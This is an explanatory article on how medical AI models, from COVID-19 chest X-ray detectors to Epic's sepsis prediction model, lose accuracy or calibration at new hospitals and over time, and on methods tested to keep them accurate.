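Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built detectors by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learnt, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021.

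Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their second came from the Valencia region of Spain and combined 1,596 positives from several hospitals with 96,270 negatives from one hospital. Models trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer misleading differences because it all came from one region, but models trained on it also scored high on internal tests and low on external ones.

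DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations. Simpler networks, which might have been less able to learn shortcuts, generalised no better. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently, since published images tend to show obvious disease while many patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

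They then edited the images to see which features the models used. When they swapped the small text markers that indicate left and right between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive image's odds fell by a factor of nearly 280. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold. These results are for single images, so they show that the models used such features but not how often the features decided the answer.

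The models had also learnt a real sign of COVID-19. The researchers trained another kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and it made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. It also changed the text markers and the edges of the picture.

A good score at outside hospitals doesn't prove that a model relies on signs of disease, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women are infected everywhere, a detector can gain accuracy by recognising men. Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH images of a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung could score well at any hospital that uses this treatment, but miss an untreated patient in the emergency department.

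DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They measured the loss of half that performance at new hospitals. Their claim about the remaining half is less certain, because showing that a network can recognise sex or body position doesn't establish how much of the models' score at those hospitals came from doing so.

### The usual size of the loss

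The COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case because of how researchers had assembled the data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between 2015 and early 2021, that had tested a total of 86 deep-learning algorithms on external images. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 42 of them and by at least 0.10 for 21.

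If changing hospitals made no difference, we would expect about as many gains as losses, so 70 losses out of 86 is strong evidence of a real effect. But about half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or improved. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found similar results. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Most models therefore do worse at a new hospital, as in Ng's story about the hospital down the street, but the typical loss is a few points and only a minority collapse.

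Yu and colleagues found nothing about the studies that predicted which algorithms' performance would drop most. A hospital that wants to buy a model therefore can't infer from the published study design that the model will perform nearly as well there.

The figures have weaknesses. The external datasets were usually smaller than the development datasets, which makes individual results noisy. The Radiological Society of North America's summary of the review also lists possible publication bias as a limitation. If researchers are less likely to publish a model that fails elsewhere, the true losses are larger. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, only three of the studies collected any of their data prospectively, meaning after planning the study.

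Later results from other kinds of test vary widely. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC when tested on another. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists an MRI model with an accuracy of 96.4% internally and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu. It also lists a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups, and a model based on fluid samples whose AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.72. One model of movement and handwriting had a balanced accuracy of about 82% internally, but between 38% and 65% when researchers left one language at a time out of its training.

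*Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery has removed a tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, their internal AUROCs rose slightly while their external ones tended to fall, so there is little sign among these models that newer ones work better at new hospitals. The pooled sensitivity was 0.77 internally and 0.73 externally, but the plausible range for the external estimate is 0.61 to 0.81, so the difference in sensitivity may be noise.

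Some models score higher on data from other hospitals, and the reference labels can be the reason. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports AUROCs 5–11% higher on an external set of children's X-rays. The human readers had agreed with each other on more of these images, which suggests that the cases were clearer. Unreliable labels at a new hospital can likewise lower a model's score, so a change in score doesn't measure only how well the model adapts.

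### Rankings, alarm thresholds and heatmaps

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) show that a lot can go wrong even when the AUROC holds up. They trained two networks of different designs on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, the average AUROC across eight findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 for the first network and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the second. In Hanoi, across ten findings, both networks scored higher than at NIH (0.893 against 0.829 for the first). The Hanoi labels were a consensus of five radiologists, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

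The alarm thresholds transferred much less well. Chapagai and colleagues had tuned them at NIH, where the first network detected 42% of images with oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, only about one of 121 such images reached the same threshold, although the network's AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82. Other alarms became more sensitive. The second network's sensitivity to collapsed areas of lung (atelectasis) rose from 50% to 70%.

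Losses of this kind are easier to repair than a bad ranking, because a hospital with enough diagnosed cases can choose new thresholds.

Developers often offer saliency maps as a safeguard. These heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and developers hope they will help doctors notice when a model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps help to find individual mistakes. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' alarms were false, depending on the network and site. For each alarm, the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. They compared this with a much simpler signal, the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and its alarm threshold.

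Confidence separated correct alarms from false ones with an AUROC between 0.646 and 0.685 at most sites. Heatmap concentration was close to chance in most cases. Adding it to a mistake detector that already used confidence raised the detector's AUROC by at most 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the first network worse. At NIH, where the detector learnt its rule, that network's more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct ones.

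Even confidence was only modestly useful for filtering out false alarms. In Hanoi, 57% of the first network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%.

The maps were also less accurate than people at locating findings. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the first network's map fell inside the area that reference radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, chose one inside that area 88.8% of the time. These figures measure how well the network and the radiologists located findings, not whether they would diagnose correctly at an unfamiliar hospital.

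DeGrave and colleagues had recommended that developers use explanation methods before putting any such model into hospitals. Their results are compatible with Chapagai's, which concern a doctor who has a single heatmap for one patient's prediction. DeGrave's team used heatmaps from many images to form suspicions about a model, then tested those suspicions by editing the images, which can expose a shortcut before deployment.

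### New diseases and skin tones

A new clinic may also see different diseases. In dermatology, training images come mostly from light-skinned patients and mostly show cancers and other growths. Clinics with few resources often see more patients with darker skin and more eczema and infections, so if a model fails there, either difference could be responsible. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in a preprint, *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*.

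The researchers compared four networks. The first was trained on 35,346 images of skin growths, DermLIP and MONET on broad collections of dermatology images and text, and DINOv3 on everyday pictures. They kept each network's internal features fixed and trained a simple new classifier on top of them for each dataset. This training included labelled examples of the unfamiliar diseases, so a low score on those diseases means that the features don't distinguish them well, and not merely that the network had no labels for them.

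Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the categories, was as follows.

| Network | Growths on the skin | Mostly unfamiliar conditions | Gap between best and worst skin-tone groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer network's score of 0.21 is poor, since guessing among the seven categories of unfamiliar conditions would score 0.14. Its gap between skin tones was much smaller than this fall in its score. The gaps had no consistent direction, as the cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

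This is weak evidence that skin tone matters little. Each skin-tone group had only 55–77 test images, and the uncertainty about each gap is large (from 0.03 to 0.28 for the cancer network). The skin-tone test also involved only judging whether a growth was malignant, while the test on unfamiliar conditions involved choosing one of seven categories, so the sizes of the two effects aren't strictly comparable. The study couldn't measure what happens when skin tone and disease change together, as they would in a real clinic, and both test datasets came from the United States. Still, it makes it doubtful that adding images of darker skin to a cancer dataset would be enough to prepare a model for a clinic where many patients have eczema.

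### More patients or more hospitals

The theory of shortcuts suggests that a model needs data from varied hospitals more than it needs more patients from the same one. The pneumonia results give this some support. The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had the highest AUROC in Indiana, 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained at one hospital. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap. The model trained on both also had more data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

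In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on the two hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
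| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospitals differed in their pneumonia rates, the better the model did on the pooled data and the worse it did in Indiana. There were so few Indiana cases that the differences between the Indiana scores could be chance, but the shortcut explanation predicts this order, whichever hospital has the higher rate.

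Training on images from more hospitals isn't enough by itself. A second hospital helps the model learn what pneumonia looks like under other conditions, but if its pneumonia rate is very different, the model can also learn a new shortcut by recognising the hospital. The COVID-19 datasets were an extreme case. All 112,120 of their NIH images were negative, so a model couldn't learn from them to ignore the features of NIH images. The usual methods for making a model ignore an image's source can't help in this case, because the model would also have to ignore the only distinction between sick and healthy in the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while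 better data had "a very sizable impact".

Training methods may still help. In *CIV-DG*, Bai, Su and Nie (2026) used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five medical centres that is part of WILDS, a set of benchmarks for testing models under realistic distribution shifts. After ordinary training, the network's internal features grouped the slides by centre, much as X-ray networks can identify the hospital an image came from. Its accuracy was 88.5% overall but only 55.2% in the worst-performing group, little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Three existing methods for handling shifts raised worst-group accuracy to 67.8–69.9%, and the team's own method raised it to 70.5%.

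These gains look larger than those in the benchmark experiments that Dwork and colleagues cite, where carefully tuned ordinary training was highly competitive. One reason may be that Bai and colleagues selected slides so that an artificial patient attribute was correlated with particular centres, which is the problem their method is designed to solve. Even the best method left a gap of more than 20 points between the average and the worst group.

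Broad pretraining, another source of variety, doesn't guarantee that a model will work well at a new hospital. The networks of Zech's and DeGrave's teams were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and still used hospital markers. Pretraining on medical data also left room for improvement in a study by Bai and colleagues. They started from MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text, and left out each of three large chest X-ray datasets in turn. Ordinary training reached an average AUROC of 0.801 on the left-out data, while their own method, which also uses each patient's age and sex, reached 0.842 from the same starting model.

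The dermatology experiment has the clearest evidence that broad training helps. The scores of the three broadly trained networks fell by 0.16 to 0.18 on the unfamiliar conditions, while the cancer network's score fell by 0.41. DINOv3 had no special training in dermatology and still did better on those conditions than the cancer network, which suggests that narrow training had discarded information that helps tell eczema from an infection but doesn't help recognise cancer. The networks also differed in design and in the amount of training data, so breadth may not fully explain the result. With only ten labelled images per category, DermLIP scored 0.52 on growths and 0.41 on the unfamiliar conditions, where the cancer network scored 0.19.

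## How prediction models performed in daily hospital use

Tests on stored X-rays show how well a model ranks images. A hospital that uses a model every day must also choose an alarm threshold, cope with late laboratory results and find staff to answer the alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example because independent teams have tested both of its versions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 using data from the medical record.

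### Version 1

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

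In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the external tests of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65. The uncertainty range, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below Epic's figures. Results for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

The pooled figure of 0.65 covers 922,754 patient encounters but only three studies. Two took place at Michigan, and the third supplied nine of the eleven results. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to what a given hospital should expect.

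Across those nine hospitals, the AUROC tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. In the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, it was 0.54 and 0.56. In the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. The disease rate doesn't affect AUROC by itself, so the difference probably comes from something that varies with the rate, such as how ill the other patients are. Sepsis is harder to pick out on a ward where most people have abnormal blood pressure and blood test results.

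Some Epic models lost less. The Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care and deaths on the ward, had an AUROC of 0.80 in Epic's own tests and a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests. The readmission model fell from 0.73 to 0.70, and the model that predicts death within about a year fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

### Why version 1 fell short of Epic's figures

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order can raise a patient's score after the doctor has recognised the problem. The prediction then counts as correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alarm.

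Dutta and colleagues cite a test of this by Kamran and colleagues (2024) at Michigan. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.62 when the researchers counted all scores before sepsis, but only 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only the scores from before treatment began. The model's ability to predict sepsis at that hospital apparently came mostly from signs that doctors had already begun treating it.

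Alarms in Houston also tended to come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. In half of the 2,253 visits with both an alarm and sepsis, the alarm came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6% of all alarms were followed by the onset of sepsis within six hours. The figure rises to 31.4% if an alarm counts as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any time during the visit, even before the alarm.

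Epic and its critics also defined sepsis differently. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about what sepsis is and when it starts. The choice of definition may greatly affect the model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues mention a study by Cull and colleagues (2023) that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. Cull's patients came from a different hospital, though, so the codes may not fully explain the result.

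Distribution shift therefore explains only part of the problem. A model that gives its alert only after a doctor orders antibiotics would have been little use as a warning at Epic's own development sites too, and a generous definition of sepsis could have hidden that. But in one study that used the same method at nine hospitals, the model's AUROC differed by up to 0.18 between them, and neither the late alerts nor the definition obviously explains that difference.

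### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. The new version replaced a regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals could fine-tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. In Epic's own tests, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits that ended without admission, at four US health systems. Each system had fine-tuned version 2 of the model before switching to it, and the data start from the day of its switch. A patient counted as having sepsis if organ function worsened by a set amount around the time that doctors took a culture and started antibiotics. To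 compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
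| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Per 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 patients have sepsis. The model catches 25 of them and raises about 163 false alarms. At MetroHealth, it catches 11 of 18 and raises about 39 false alarms. The model's alarms are more reliable at MetroHealth because its specificity is much higher there, even though MetroHealth has the lowest sepsis rate, which by itself would make alarms less reliable.

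Version 2's warnings also came early enough to be useful, with a median lead time before sepsis that ranged from about two hours at Emory to about ten in Oregon. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, so version 2 seems to have largely avoided version 1's dependence on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

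Version 1 kept running silently at the same sites, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. This comparison is stronger evidence of progress than one with the pooled AUROC of 0.65, which came from different patients and used different definitions. However, it can't show how much of the gain came from fine-tuning, because no site ran version 2 without fine-tuning.

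The comparison favours version 2 in one respect, because staff saw its alarms but not those of version 1. If an alarm prompts a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm then looks correct. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the switch and found no significant change, so this effect was probably small. The definition also excludes patients whose sepsis was never treated, so the study can't show whether the model finds patients whom doctors miss entirely.

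### What happens if a hospital copies a threshold

If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, patients whose highest score was between 14 and 36 would no longer trigger an alarm. If half of the 25 patients with sepsis whom the model now catches per 1,000 encounters were in that group, it would catch only 12 or 13 of the 41 who have sepsis, about 30%. Staff would also answer fewer false alarms, so they might well conclude that the model was working better.

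Copying the threshold of 14 to Emory would catch more than 60% of cases there, but it would also cause more false alarms. Dutta and colleagues studied version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. At a low threshold of 9, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for initial evaluation doesn't avoid the problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used it in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* and found a sensitivity of 62% at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine near Boston. The same threshold would give a sensitivity of less than 60% at Michigan and at least 60% at the other three systems in the table.

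The chest X-ray networks in the previous section had a similar problem with thresholds from the NIH. In version 2, the problem also arises because each health system fine-tuned the model on local records. A score of 30 at Emory and one at Michigan therefore come from different models, and the design doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing.

The same threshold can give different positive predictive values even within one hospital. Two of the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed tested version 1 at Michigan with a threshold of 6. The positive predictive value was 12% in one and 8% in the other, although the AUROCs were almost the same (0.63 and 0.62). The studies found sepsis in 6.6% and 4.9% of patients respectively, which explains some of the difference in predictive value.

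### Patient mix and exclusions

The model's higher AUROC at MetroHealth (0.92, compared with 0.82 at Michigan) may reflect an easier mix of patients rather than better prediction. The median encounter at MetroHealth lasted 0.2 days, or about five hours, compared with 0.9 days at Michigan and 1.25 in Oregon. This suggests that most MetroHealth encounters were emergency visits by people who soon went home. A high AUROC is easier to achieve when the comparison group includes many people with minor problems, such as sprained ankles.

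This effect can be large. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits without admission, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. When Dutta and colleagues instead scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. These differences within one health system using one model are about as large as the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth.

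Hospitals also differ in where sepsis begins. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis acquired in hospital is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

The study also excluded a larger share of sepsis cases at some sites than at others. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that first hour without a blood count. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 15.4% in Oregon, 9.8% at Emory and 20.0% at MetroHealth.

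If we count those patients as missed, a sensitivity of 60% becomes 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. This count is harsh, since someone who arrives with sepsis may need a doctor more than a prediction. But a hospital that buys the model to catch sepsis early should know that the model may have no reliable prediction for up to three in ten cases. That share depends partly on how fast the laboratory works, which is unrelated to the model's quality.

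### Three definitions of sepsis

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently from March to August 2024 and compared its scores with three official definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model. US hospitals report their quality of care under SEP-1, which requires signs of inflammation as well as organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

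| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value at the best-balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The patients and the scores are identical in all three rows. Changing the definition alone moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. So when two hospitals report different results for a sepsis model, we can't attribute the difference to the hospitals unless we know they used the same definition.

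The table also shows why a higher AUROC need not mean more useful alarms. SEP-1 has the highest AUROC, but it covers fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3. The model ranks those cases very well, yet they are so rare that most alarms are still false. Even at very high thresholds, the positive predictive value did not exceed 50% under any definition.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the test of whether the model's scores merely reflect what doctors already suspect. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics didn't lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. The improvement over version 1 therefore remains when scores after antibiotic orders are excluded, but version 2 may still benefit from lactate tests ordered by doctors who suspect sepsis.

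### Scoring patients or predictions

Most of these AUROCs count each hospital stay as a single case. Tuttle and colleagues examined what this leaves out, using 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine and version 2 without local fine-tuning.

The first analysis evaluated the model by patient. It used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began for those who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one.

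They then tested how well the model predicted sepsis. At every hour of a stay, they took the model's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

Scoring by patient hides some mistakes. Suppose a patient triggers an alarm on Monday, recovers, triggers another on Wednesday and develops sepsis three hours later. She counts as a success, and Monday's false alarm is not counted because it falls outside the eight-hour window. Researchers can choose that window only because they already know when sepsis began, which a nurse on Monday does not. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave much sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with sepsis), so they had less time to trigger a false alarm.

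Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after staff have dealt with it, which is a workflow decision and not part of the model. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, and the model lost nearly all its remaining ability to rank patients. They suggest that patients who will develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which then silences the later, correct one.

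The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is larger than other teams have found. Wong and colleagues also scored predictions one by one, with a 12-hour horizon, and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Local fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, but the method may explain more, because Tuttle's team calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest soon after admission. A model that gives high scores early on therefore gets a higher AUROC when all the hours are pooled, but not under Tuttle's method.

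The better way to score a model depends on how the hospital uses it. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch can reasonably score by patient, but one that interrupts a nurse with every alarm should score by prediction. By that measure, false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones in all the studies. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would need to check 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

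### Four unchanged models over time

These results compare hospitals or methods over a few months. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds in that time. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

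| System | AUROC before use | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Calibration slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, calibration worsened before the AUROC did. During the first six months, their calibration slopes fell by 0.13, while their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, which could easily be chance. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the worsening calibration.

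By the later period, System A's slope was 0.71 and its intercept was −0.36. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 13%. Staff who act when the predicted risk passes a fixed level would then be relying on inaccurate risk estimates, even though the model still ranks patients fairly well.

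System D doesn't fit this account. Its AUROC fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.79, and nearly half of that fall came in the first six months, when the change in its calibration slope was still within the range of chance. So checking calibration alone can also miss a decline in performance.

Kopanitsa then looked for measurements that moved with the calibration slope. Missing inputs had the most consistent link, which was clear in all four systems. In System A, when the share of missing inputs rose by one standard deviation, the slope was lower by 0.42 standard deviations. For late data the figure was 0.35. For changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics it was 0.05, which is compatible with no link, and these changes had no clear link with the slope in the other three systems either. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results that hadn't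 arrived yet and notes that staff hadn't finished.

This is plausible, because a model trained on complete records may make overconfident predictions when half of a record is missing. It is also useful, because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately but may wait up to two weeks to learn whether a System B patient had sepsis, and up to eight weeks for a diagnosis in System C.

The evidence is still limited. The study has one author, covers one organisation and does not name the systems, so outsiders can't check the figures against other data on the same products. It also shows only associations. Missing inputs rose as calibration worsened, but anything else that changed gradually over those months, such as treatment, could have caused the decline. Demographics may have hardly changed within one organisation over two years, in which case they couldn't explain much of it. Kopanitsa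 cautions against concluding that the patient population is irrelevant, and the large differences between hospitals in the sepsis studies support this caution.

Dutta and colleagues found no drift in version 2 over almost six months. This doesn't contradict Kopanitsa, because Dutta's team tracked weekly AUROC and a related measure of precision but not weekly calibration. Systems A and B would also have looked nearly as stable over a similar period. The pattern in Systems A and B matches that of the seven kidney-injury models Guan and colleagues described.

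### The COVID-19 pandemic

A hospital has time to react to gradual drift, but the pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Extra alerts, such as those at Michigan before it switched off version 1, can come from a less accurate model, sicker patients, or both.

Tests of Epic's Deterioration Index help to separate these explanations. In results that Patel and colleagues collected from Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 for both COVID-19 patients and other patients, even though 20.6% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of the others. A separate Michigan study of 392 COVID-19 patients found an AUROC of 0.79, but another team's study of 500 such patients found 0.63. The model therefore ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as other patients in some groups, but not in all.

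A rise in the rate of deterioration from 4.2% to 20.6% would produce many more alarms even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, for example, the model would raise about 121 alarms per 1,000 ordinary patients, of which 21% would be correct. Per 1,000 COVID-19 patients, it would raise about 203 alarms, two-thirds more, of which 61% would be correct.

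A sepsis alarm can correctly warn that a patient is in danger and still lead to ineffective treatment. For example, staff may respond to an alarm about a patient with COVID-19 by starting antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

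## Tests of ways to keep a hospital model accurate

Remedies for lost accuracy differ in how much local data they need. Some training methods need none, because they are meant to produce a model that works at hospitals whose data the developers never had. A hospital that has recent records but no outcomes yet can check whether its patient population has changed. Once it has outcomes, it can correct the model's risk estimates or retrain the model.

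### Training methods that need no local data

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error over all the training patients. Domain generalisation methods change this goal, often by penalising the model for relying on features that behave differently from one training hospital to another. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training was hard to beat. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, cite this work and add that the methods have had limited success on patient records too.

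Zhang and Li (2026) report a better result in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*. They used records from four hospital systems to predict deaths in hospital, readmissions within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. They trained on three of the systems and tested on the fourth.

Their network condenses a patient's record into a list of numbers, then predicts the outcome from that list. Training adds two penalties. The first grows as a separate classifier gets better at identifying the patient's hospital from the list. The second, a form of invariant risk minimisation, grows when the best way to predict outcomes from the list differs between hospitals.

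| Training method | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC at the new hospital | Calibration error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Pretraining by filling in hidden parts of records | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| Practice-invariant training | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

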